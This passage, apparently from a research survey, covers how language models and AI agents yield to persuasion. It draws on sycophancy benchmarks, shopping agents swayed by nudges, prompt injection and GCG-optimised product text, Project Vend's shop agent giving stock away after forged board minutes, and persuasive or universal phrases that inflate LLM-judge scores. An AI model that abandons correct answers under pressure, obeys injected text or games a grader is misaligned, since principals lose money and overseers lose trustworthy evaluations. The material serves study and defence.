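However, a model should take new reasons into account. If the user pastes the opening hours from the museum's website, the model should probably switch its answer to Tuesday, even though it usually can't check that he copied them correctly.

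The example also shows why counting changed answers is a crude measure. If the model had started at 0.6, the same objection would have lowered its confidence to 0.43, and it would have been right to change its answer. A model that starts at 0.8 and ignores the objection gives the same answer as one that correctly moves to 0.67.

### Evidence, agreement or a change of role

A model that switches its answer to Tuesday may have treated the user's claim as evidence, since the user might live next door to the museum. It may also have switched out of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers, including Tan and colleagues, often attribute sycophancy to preference training, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

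The model may also be playing a role. If the user sets up a game in which the museum closes on Tuesdays, "Tuesday" is the correct answer within the game and doesn't show that the model would answer differently outside it. Real users may never say whether they are correcting the model or setting up a hypothetical.

Huang and colleagues gave models system prompts that assigned them traits such as low self-esteem, which is similar to assigning a role. On general knowledge questions, this lowered GPT-4o mini's resistance to persuasion from 84.0% to 64.5%. The prompt may have made the model easier to persuade, or the model may have been following an instruction to act like someone who is easy to persuade. Huang and colleagues do not claim that these prompts reproduce human mental states.

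Researchers could distinguish updating on evidence from sycophancy by having the user and the evidence support different answers. Suppose the user says the museum closes on Mondays but pastes a notice from the museum that lists Tuesday as the closing day. A model that updates on evidence should answer Tuesday, while a sycophantic one should agree with the user. To test whether the model is playing a role, researchers could ask it to stop and answer again. Most experiments don't include these conditions, so a changed answer could have any of the three causes.

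### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

Tan and colleagues tested nine models in an experiment they call DuET-PD. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers difficult material in subjects such as law and science, and from SALAD-Bench, which tests whether models can pick the safe answer. The user argued for the right answer if the model's first answer was wrong, and for the most plausible wrong answer if the model's first answer was right.

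Each conversation had three persuasive messages. Every message stated which answer was supposedly correct and, except in a baseline of bare repetition, added an appeal to logic, evidence, experts, authorities or emotion. These were the MMLU-Pro results for four of the models after the third message, averaged over all the techniques:

| Model | Correct at the start | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Correct after misleading persuasion |
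|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 85.3% | 51.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.1% | 96.4% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 40.0% | 85.0% | 67.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 1.3% |

GPT-4o was the most resistant model that Tan and colleagues tested, but it still did poorly, keeping just under half of its correct answers. They write that it retained its correct stance in only 27.32% of cases, but that figure is its accuracy over all the questions, including the 44% it got wrong at the start.

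They also see a trade-off in which more capable models resist correction more, since GPT-4o accepted fewer corrections than Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama also accepted almost every false answer, so its high correction rate is poor evidence that it could recognise a good correction. The difference between the two rates is more informative. GPT-4o accepted corrections 34 percentage points more often than falsehoods, compared with only 2 points for Llama.

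Even GPT-4o's 34 points may overstate how well it judged the arguments. The corrections were on questions it had got wrong, where it was probably less confident initially. A model that gave in whenever it was unsure, regardless of the argument, would also accept more corrections than falsehoods. Researchers could check this by comparing how often the model accepts corrections and falsehoods on questions where its initial confidence was equal.

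The content of the arguments had a modest effect on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Averaged over both question sets, they abandoned 32.2% of their right answers under bare repetition and 40.9% when given invented evidence. Logical arguments and appeals to authority were about as effective as invented evidence, but emotional appeals were only about two points more effective than repetition. On the seven open models, bare repetition succeeded 76.0% of the time, no other technique did better, and emotional appeals did about 10 points worse. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the appeals and nobody rated how convincing they were, so skilled human writers might have changed more answers.

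GPT-4o changed its answers much less often on the safety questions. It abandoned only 12.5% of its right answers, but it also accepted only 26.3% of corrections. Most of the open models did worse, accepting falsehoods more often than corrections. Newer versions of three open models also abandoned more safe answers than their predecessors, with Llama's share rising from 80.6% to 94.2%. Tan and colleagues suspect that preference training is the cause, but they didn't test this. All of these models are now old.

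### When answers change

Huang and colleagues looked more closely at when argument changes a model's answer. They tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether social media posts contained implicit hate speech. To avoid ambiguous cases, they kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with a probability of at least 95%.

When Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, changed an answer, it did so after the first persuasive message 82.5% of the time. GPT-4o mini resisted much longer and kept most of its answers on general knowledge and hate speech through all four messages.

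Tan and colleagues also found that the first message had the most impact. If later objections largely repeat the first, the first should carry the most new information, so an early change isn't necessarily a sign of gullibility. But the answers changed worryingly often. On questions that GPT-4o found almost certain, Llama 3.2 3B kept its answer in only about 3.5% of cases.

The models were easiest to persuade into wrong answers on medical questions. Before any additional persuasive tactics, average resistance across the six models was 18.0% on these questions, compared with 43.5% on general knowledge. Even GPT-4o mini's resistance fell from 84.0% on general knowledge to 42.9% on medical questions. This is worrying for medical use, because a confident but mistaken patient could easily apply the same pressure.

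Larger models weren't always more resistant. Qwen 2.5 7B's resistance score averaged 49.3%, compared with 32.5% for the 72B version. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that training matters more than size. But the larger model did slightly better on general knowledge, and most of the gap came from the hate-speech questions, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement. Their formula also counts only changes from right to wrong as failures, so a less accurate model can look more resistant than it is because it gets credit for questions it got wrong from the start.

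When Huang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence along with each answer, average resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. They had hoped it would rise, because people who reflect on their attitudes tend to defend them better. GPT-4o mini lost 18.7 points on average, but Mistral 7B gained 36.3 points on general knowledge in the baseline condition, and Llama 3.2 3B mostly improved too.

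Before a model changed its answer, its stated confidence usually fell from an average of about 4.2 out of 5. An application could treat such a drop as a warning sign, although asking for confidence scores may make the model easier to persuade. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating confidence may expose uncertainty or interfere with the main task, but they didn't test these explanations.

They also tried two remedies. In one, a system prompt told the model to maintain correct answers even when it met persuasive arguments. In the other, they fine-tuned each model on 400 conversations of the kind in which models had given in, teaching it to identify the persuasive tactics and keep the correct answer. These were the resistance rates without the confidence question:

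| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The instruction achieved most of the improvement that fine-tuning did on the models where fine-tuning worked, and it did better than fine-tuning on both Llama models. Fine-tuned models still answered most questions correctly before persuasion. But these tests used only misleading arguments, so a model that ignored every objection would have scored 100%.

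### Fifty repetitions, then an argument

In 2026, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona published a test in *Scientific Reports* that used much longer conversations. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). Annotators who didn't know which of the seven models had written a reply decided whether it affirmed the statement.

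GPT-3.5 affirmed three of the 100 statements after the first message and 18 after the fiftieth. It affirmed a statement in 12.3% of its 5,000 replies, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.08%, or four replies, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other four models stayed below 1.5%. These rates may slightly overstate agreement, because the annotators also counted replies that rejected the statement but made some other serious error.

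Financial Express reports in *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* that GPT-3.5 went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the statement in 34 of the 100 conversations. The researchers call this "reverberation". It is hard to explain as a response to evidence, since the user provided no new evidence for either answer. Random variation between replies could explain some of it, and earlier replies in the context may also affect whether the model later agrees.

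Repetition was somewhat more effective for obscure statements, meaning those with few Google results. They made up 18% of the statements but 23.4% of the affirmations, so models affirmed them about 1.4 times as often as the others. The researchers suggest that models have seen less training text on these subjects. If so, a model should be less certain about them at the start, but it shouldn't become steadily less certain as the user repeats the claim.

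The second experiment used 33 increasingly forceful messages, from mild disagreement to direct insults, with the false statement added periodically. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that most models affirmed falsehoods less often in this experiment. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 12.3% to 2.6%, and the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini was only 0.1%. The open dispute may have made it clearer that the user wanted an answer about the facts. But the two experiments also differed in length and in how often the false statement appeared, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of arguing. The messages escalated in tone rather than in the quality of evidence, so the experiment shows little about how models respond to good arguments.

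DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, with a rate that rose from 1% to 22.2%. However, it often replied sarcastically, and ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) notes that the annotators agreed with each other least often about this model. In the university's announcement, *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, Kelley attributes this result mostly to sarcasm that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret. Counting a sarcastic "of course cheese is green" as agreement would make DeepSeek look far more persuadable than it was.

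All seven models were old when the study appeared, and the researchers warn that current versions may behave differently. Evans (2026), in *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem*, reports on a more recent audit at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) that tested Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. The RIT researchers asked more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. Each model had to produce true and false statements, verify them, and respond again after a user nudged it towards a falsehood.

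According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, Claude was best at resisting falsehoods, followed by ChatGPT and Grok, while Gemini and DeepSeek accepted them nearly half the time. Some leading chatbots were evidently still vulnerable in early 2026. The results may not carry over to subjects where errors matter more, such as medicine.

### Training models to accept good corrections

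A model that ignored every correction would keep all its mistakes, so developers want it to change its answer more often when the user is right than when the user is wrong.

Tan and colleagues compared two ways of training Llama 3.1 8B. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. Resistance-only training rewarded correct first answers and replies that refuted misleading arguments. Balanced training, which they call Holistic DPO, also rewarded replies that accepted correct arguments. Their method extends persuasion-balanced training, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues proposed in 2025 to teach models when to resist persuasion and when to accept it.

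The researchers tested the trained models on questions they had kept out of training:

| Training | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Resistance only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Balanced | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

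Resistance-only training produced a model that hardly ever changed its answers. After balanced training, the model accepted most corrections and few falsehoods on the safety questions, but it still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its correct answers on the knowledge questions.

This difference makes sense because the wording of a safety question often helps a model work out which answer is safe, while a hard question about law or chemistry requires knowledge the model may not have. Training can teach a model to defer less, but without that knowledge it can't tell a good correction from a bad one.

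Suppose half of all users correct the model whenever it is wrong, and the other half mislead it whenever it is right. Resistance-only training would then lower the share of answers that end up correct on the knowledge questions, from the original model's 50% to 40%, but raise it on the safety questions from 48% to 90%. Balanced training would raise it on both, to 52% on the knowledge questions and 87% on the safety questions.

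Resistance-only training did slightly better on safety, mainly because both kinds of training raised the model's initial accuracy from 72% to about 90%, which left little to gain from accepting corrections. On the knowledge questions, where the model was wrong more than half the time, resistance-only training did worse than no extra training. The best balance between resisting and accepting objections also depends on the users, since an application for specialists should presumably give objections more weight than one open to the public.

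These results come from one small model. After balanced training, the model initially answered only about 50 of the safety questions wrong, so the 70.3% correction rate is fairly uncertain. The test also used the same persuasive techniques as the training, so it is unclear whether the model would handle unfamiliar ones equally well.

A system prompt had much less effect. Tan and colleagues used one to tell the same model to consider all evidence carefully, accept correct information and not be swayed by incorrect information. On the knowledge questions, the model still abandoned 94.8% of its right answers.

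### What a changed answer reveals about the model

Persuasion leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a changed answer may not last beyond the conversation. Rodriguez and colleagues took replies in which models had affirmed a false statement and gave them back to the same models in new conversations. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of their errors, and Llama 3 70B corrected 96%. GPT-3.5 corrected only 32%, so its mistakes can't all have come from pressure in the earlier conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors, too few to support a conclusion.

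A model can give a false reply even when it has the correct information. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested models with pairs of brand and generic names for the same drug. The models could match the names almost perfectly, but when asked to write medical advice that made sense only if the two names referred to different drugs, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt explicitly allowed them to reject the request, GPT-4 rejected 32 and GPT-4o rejected 31.

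One of the RIT researchers says that models "can internally recognize that a claim is false" and still go along with it. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that a model can call a claim false in one context and accept it in another. These outputs don't directly show what the model represented internally when it agreed with the user.

Huang and colleagues' separate yes-or-no checks have the same limitation. They describe the checks as measuring actual belief shifts rather than surface-level replies. The checks do rule out that a model only agreed politely in conversation and would answer a direct question correctly. But the persuasive messages are still in the model's context when it answers, so a model that had accepted Tuesday as the premise of a game, or was trying to please the user, could also answer "Tuesday" in the check.

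To find out more, researchers would have to examine the model's activations. They could train a probe, a simple classifier, to use these activations to tell true statements from false ones, then apply it before and after the persuasion. If the probe still classified "The museum closes on Mondays" as true after the model answered "Tuesday", this would be evidence that persuasion had changed the answer more than the model's internal representation of the fact.

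However, the probe might be detecting something else, such as what the user believes or which word the model is about to produce. Researchers would need to test the probe in conversations where the user's belief or the model's next word does not indicate what is true, and then alter the activations to see whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

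## Can persuasion change the decisions of models that act for someone?

Persuasion can change what models buy, charge and agree to on someone's behalf. How easily it does so seems to depend on the model and on how clearly its instructions define a good choice. These models are agents, meaning they can take actions such as placing an order, and the person an agent acts for is its principal.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to protect against a seller who wants an agent to buy one brand of coffee instead of another. The agent is free to buy either brand, so the seller doesn't have to overcome a refusal, as a user who wants a chatbot to call him a jerk might. The principal, the person the agent acts for, bears the loss and usually doesn't see what the seller wrote. Many models correct a false statement when it comes up again in a new chat, but the loss from a bad purchase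 can outlast the conversation because the agent has already spent the money.

### A test for improper influence

Wording that carries information the principal cares about should affect an agent's choice. A tester can check for improper influence by changing the wording while keeping price, quality and the principal's goals fixed, then seeing whether the choice changes.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for the cheapest electric kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres and has a two-year guarantee. Two kettles qualify, A at £32 and B at £38. When both have plain descriptions, the agent buys A in 95 of 100 trials. The seller of B then adds a line about happy families who love their kettle, and the agent buys A in only 60 of 100. Nothing the user asked about has changed, so the slogan has moved 35 of every 100 purchases to the more expensive kettle, raising the average price the user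 pays by £2.10.

If the seller instead cut the price of B to £30, the agent should switch. Customer ratings are irrelevant to this user, but if he had asked for a reliable kettle, a high rating would be evidence of quality. In that case, the tester should put the same rating in both versions of the listing and vary only the language around it. The tester should also try the slogan on kettle A and compare several plain descriptions, since a model may react to any change of wording.

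Lies about facts need separate treatment. If a seller claims that a one-litre kettle holds 1.5 litres, the claim doesn't change the kettle's quality, so an agent's decision to buy it because of the claim would count as improper influence. But a careful person might believe the claim too, and the remedy is to check it rather than to make the agent less impressionable.

### Preselected options and popular products

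A nudge is a small change in how options appear that predictably shifts people's choices without removing any option or greatly changing the incentives. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested two nudges on 3,600 agents that shopped in a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk, coffee and pasta. One group saw a product already selected in each category, another saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction, and a control group saw neither nudge.

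The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies, with reasoning either switched off or set to high. The researchers also varied which product they nudged agents towards, so an agent that ignored the nudges would pick the nudged product about half the time. These were the estimated rates across all six models:

| Condition | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
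|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest-satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Both nudges, preselecting a product and labelling one, worked on every model, and they had a stronger effect than on the people in the experiment this one was adapted from. Reasoning roughly halved the odds that an agent kept the preselected product. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept it 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, about chance. Reasoning also raised the odds of choosing the labelled product by 71%. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges work instead of making agents robust. However, the increase was only two percentage points, because nearly all the agents were already choosing the labelled product.

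It is also unclear whether the agents chose badly. The prompt asked them to pick their "preferred" product for a meal with friends, and gave no budget or other criterion. High customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose a product, so the label reporting it changed the evidence as well as the presentation. Preselecting a product mostly changes the presentation, but a shopper with no preference loses nothing by accepting it. A stricter experiment would state what the user wants and then nudge agents towards the worse product.

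In an earlier experiment, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game that other researchers had used with people. Players score points by choosing between baskets of prizes, and can spend points to see what is inside. In half of the rounds, the game offered a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total. People earned about 161 points on average without the default and 175 with it. GPT-4o mini earned 179.54 with the default but 143 without it, less than the 150 that random choices would earn, because it spent too many points looking inside the baskets.

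GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku also earned exactly 179.54 points with the default, most likely because all four models accepted it every time. That was a good strategy in this game, where perfect play would have earned 183.64. Always accepting the default would be expensive if a seller chose it. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove their sensitivity to nudges. All eight models tested are now old.

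### Sellers' claims in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which models act for both customers and businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with their agents and pays for an order. Its instructions are to meet all the requirements at the lowest price. The customer's gain from each transaction is:

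utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $11 on average (an invented figure), its value is $22, and a customer who gets it for $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12. If he required live music and the restaurant has none, he loses the $10.

The researchers then added manipulative text to a business's description. In three versions, the business claimed awards it hadn't won, invented satisfied customers and reviews, or warned of food poisoning at its competitors. Two other versions used prompt injection, with text that posed as system instructions. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments the business received.

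Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, usually averaging fewer than one payment to the manipulative business, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injections often redirected all their payments to that business, and ordinary sales tactics also increased the payments it received. The customers had asked only for certain items and amenities at the lowest price, so awards and popularity should have made no difference. These three models therefore failed a test similar to the fixed-facts test.

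Sonnet 4.5 ignored invented popularity in the marketplace, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with the satisfaction label every time in the grocery experiment. The instructions may explain the difference. The marketplace agents had their customers' exact requirements, while the grocery shoppers had no criterion except their own preference. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways, but researchers could check it by repeating the grocery experiment with a clear shopping brief.

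Agents that resisted sales talk still favored whichever offer came first. When several businesses sent offers, the agents chose the first one 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. In some conditions, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o always took the first offer. A business could gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices, even without any persuasive text. A full test of improper influence should vary the order and timing of offers as well as their wording.

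More choice also led to worse purchases. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suggest that irrelevant results led agents to contact unsuitable businesses, whose early offers they then accepted.

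### Product text written by an optimiser

A seller can also use GCG, the gradient-based search behind adversarial suffixes, to promote a product. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, studied a shopping assistant that gives a model product information and a user's question and asks it for recommendations. They used GCG to optimise a string on one product's page so that the model would be more likely to list that product first. They could also shuffle the products at each step of the search so that the string would work wherever the product appeared in the input.

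The optimised text greatly increased the chance that the assistant would recommend the product first. It fails the fixed-facts test more clearly than any slogan, because a string of odd tokens contains no information about a product's quality. But the experiment used open models such as Llama-2, which is now obsolete. GCG's strings also transfer unreliably between models, so a seller who doesn't know which model a shopper uses may do better with plain language.

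### Where persuasion ends and prompt injection begins

A seller who calls his tacos the best in town is trying to persuade a customer's shopping agent. He gives a reason to buy them, however weak, and the agent can still judge that reason by the customer's goals. If he hides a line in the menu that orders every shopping agent to choose his restaurant, he is using prompt injection, because the line is meant to replace the customer's instructions with his own.

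Grammar alone doesn't distinguish an injection from an advertisement, since advertisers also tell people to "buy now." Unlike an ordinary advertisement, an injection often claims the right to direct the buyer's agent, for instance by imitating a message from the operator. The stronger injection in *Magentic Marketplace* combined a fake emergency system message with accusations of fraud and contamination against competing restaurants. The accusations alone would have been much like the food-poisoning warnings that the researchers classed as a sales tactic.

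Optimised product text is an adversarial prompt that contains no reason and no readable instruction, but it reaches the model by the same route as an injection. Halimeh and colleagues treat nudges, such as preselected boxes and popularity labels, as a separate category because they are a normal part of online shops and an agent will encounter them even if nobody is attacking it.

The distinction matters for defence because an agent can safely ignore any line in a menu that tries to give it orders, but it still needs the dishes and prices to do its job.

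### A shop that gave in to its customers

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, and many tried to get it to misbehave. It was evidently better at resisting jailbreaks than at negotiating. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but according to Anthropic, customers persuaded it to provide numerous discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

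Good arguments didn't have a lasting effect either. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius better tools, which showed what it had paid for each item and let it collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and financial decisions needed its approval.

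The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. After Seymour's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic credits the new procedures more than it credits Seymour. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

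Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* put more pressure on both versions in late 2025. Joanna Stern's account, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes how one reporter convinced the first version, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a free-for-all. This fits the gradual yielding to persuasion that Huang and colleagues mention, citing Bozdag and colleagues (2025). Another reporter invented a company rule that required the machine to stop charging, and all its prices went to zero. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away.

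The second version refused to cut prices for a while. Then the first reporter produced forged company documents, including minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, which eventually accepted the news, and everything was free again.

If the documents had been real, obeying them might have been correct, since a board can overrule a chief executive. The agents' mistake was to believe a customer's claim about what the board had decided. The Soviet story is different, because even if it had been true, the agent would have had no reason to ignore its operator's instruction to make a profit. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that the long history in the context window made the agent lose track of its goals. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful makes them too generous. Neither explanation was tested in a controlled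 experiment here. The shop agent also had fewer safeguards than Anthropic's public products.

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a later Andon Labs project with much more at stake. A Claude-based agent runs a San Francisco shop with $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees.

### When agents deal with each other

People may not notice when a model acting for them gets a bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. The company ran four copies of the market at once, and in two of them it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold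 it to the same buyer for $38.

Participants nevertheless rated deals by the two models as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was fairest. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The experiment doesn't show how much of Opus's advantage came from persuasion, because Opus may also have set better asking prices or judged better when to stop.

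*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) tested persuasion between models more directly by having four models take turns trying to convince one another of false statements. GPT-4o resisted far better than the other three. Persuasion succeeded less often when the researchers checked the result with a reworded question. An operator could similarly ask an agent to reconsider a reworded version of a decision before it makes a payment.

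Adding a second agent improves a decision only if that agent brings new information or catches a mistake. Suppose one agent accepts a forged document 40% of the time (an invented figure). If a second agent with the same error rate checks it independently and either can reject it, the forgery gets through 16% of the time. If the second agent makes all the same mistakes, or trusts the first, the rate stays at 40%. The agents Claudius and Seymour ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

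Two agents approved a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The objection was useful deliberation because it gave them a relevant fact that neither had considered. Conformity, by contrast, is a change of mind that comes only from seeing what others have decided. Halimeh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Weng and colleagues in which models sided with a majority even when it was wrong. If five agents have all read the same forged minutes, their agreement is little better evidence than one agent's opinion.

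Researchers could test whether an agent is responding to evidence or conforming by showing it another agent's evidence without the verdict, and then the verdict without the evidence. An agent that changes its decision only when shown the evidence is responding to evidence. If the verdict alone changes its decision, the agent is probably conforming, unless it has good reason to think the other agent is more reliable.

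The same problem arises when a model decides between two people. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines models as legal decision tools, cites earlier evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. Researchers could apply the fixed-facts test to such a tool by keeping the evidence and legal arguments the same, changing only which side has the more eloquent advocate, and checking whether the decision stays the same, as it should.

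## How does steering a model differ from manipulating its evaluation?

Many researchers now use LLM judges to grade other models' answers. Text inside an answer can sway the judge's decision, much as a slogan can sway a shopping agent's. When it does, the score rises even though the tested model is no better.

Evaluation-level manipulation means changing a test, its scoring or what the grader sees, so that the result changes while the behaviour the test is meant to measure stays the same. The term has no settled meaning. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation manipulation" for attempts to influence AI peer review without improving a paper's scientific evidence. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, refers instead to attacks that target the judge, and separates them from attacks that use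 a judge as a tool.

### Holding the model fixed

The test for distinguishing steering a model from manipulating its evaluation is whether the reported result still changes when the tested model's behaviour stays the same. If it does, the evaluation has changed. If the result changes only because the model answers differently, someone has steered the model.

In an invented example, one model (the solver) answers 100 maths problems and gets 60 right, and a second model grades the answers correctly. A user then persuades the solver to abandon ten correct answers. Its accuracy falls to 50%, and the grader correctly reports 50%. In another version, nobody argues with the solver, but someone adds a note to each of ten wrong answers claiming that a mathematician has checked it. The notes lead the grader to mark those answers correct and report 70%, while the solver's accuracy is still 60%.

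| | True accuracy | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 60 | 60 |
| Solver persuaded out of ten correct answers | 50 | 50 |
| Grader persuaded to accept ten wrong answers | 60 | 70 |
| Both | 50 | 60 |

In the last row, the two effects cancel out and the score looks perfectly normal. An unchanged score therefore doesn't show that nobody interfered.

The solver might also write the note about the mathematician itself. In a maths test, this is still evaluation-level manipulation, because the solver's output has changed but its maths hasn't. If the test measures honesty instead, inventing a mathematician changes the behaviour being measured, so a different score would be correct.

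Researchers can apply the same logic to the judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) keeps the graded texts fixed, changes cues unrelated to their quality, and checks whether the judge's rankings and explanations stay the same.

### Persuading the grader

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the third row of the table. They took up to 100 problems from each of six mathematical benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. The researchers tested seven techniques, each in five wordings. Most resemble Cialdini's principles, such as flattery, a claim that most people agree with the solution, or a claim that an expert has checked it. They use "consistency" to mean a suggestion that the judge has approved similar reasoning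 before.

The study reports that persuasion raised scores "by up to 8% on average", which makes the effect sound larger than it was. In the detailed results for four of the judges, 8.0% is the largest of 168 individual changes. It occurred when GPT-3.5 Turbo read the consistency appeal on one benchmark and raised its average score from 3.88 to 4.19. The published averages for each technique also leave out every case in which the score stayed the same or fell. Including those cases gives a different picture:

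| Technique | Average change where the score rose | Average change in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Authority | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Reciprocity | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Majority | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Flattery | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Pity | +0.89% | −1.0% |

Scores rose by an average of about 1% across all seven techniques, or a few hundredths of a point. Persuasion lowered the scores GPT-4o gave in 28 of 42 cases, and claims of majority support lowered them on every benchmark. Perhaps GPT-4o treated such claims as a sign of a weaker answer.

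Hwang and colleagues still have good reason to call the judges vulnerable, because someone trying to cheat can test several techniques and keep the best one, and consistency and reciprocity nearly always raised the score. Techniques also work better in pairs. When Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model, was the judge, combining consistency with an appeal to its identity as a logical model raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%.

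The researchers tested two countermeasures on the same small judge, using one benchmark. Telling it to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency and pity, but had little effect on identity and reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step before grading tended to increase the bias, because its reasoning often incorporated the persuasive claims.

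### Universal phrases and null models

Earlier attacks on judges used much stranger text. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it followed. Their program tried the words of an English word list one at a time, kept the one that raised the average score most, then chose the next word the same way. This simple search did better than GCG. It needed only 40 summaries to find a four-word phrase that raised the average score of new summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. For conversational replies, another phrase raised the average from 2.93 to 4.63.

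These scores came from FlanT5-xl, a small model that the researchers attacked directly. When they tried the phrases on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the phrases transferred well for some qualities of the conversational replies but had mixed results for summaries. All of these judges are obsolete, so the numbers are now of historical interest.

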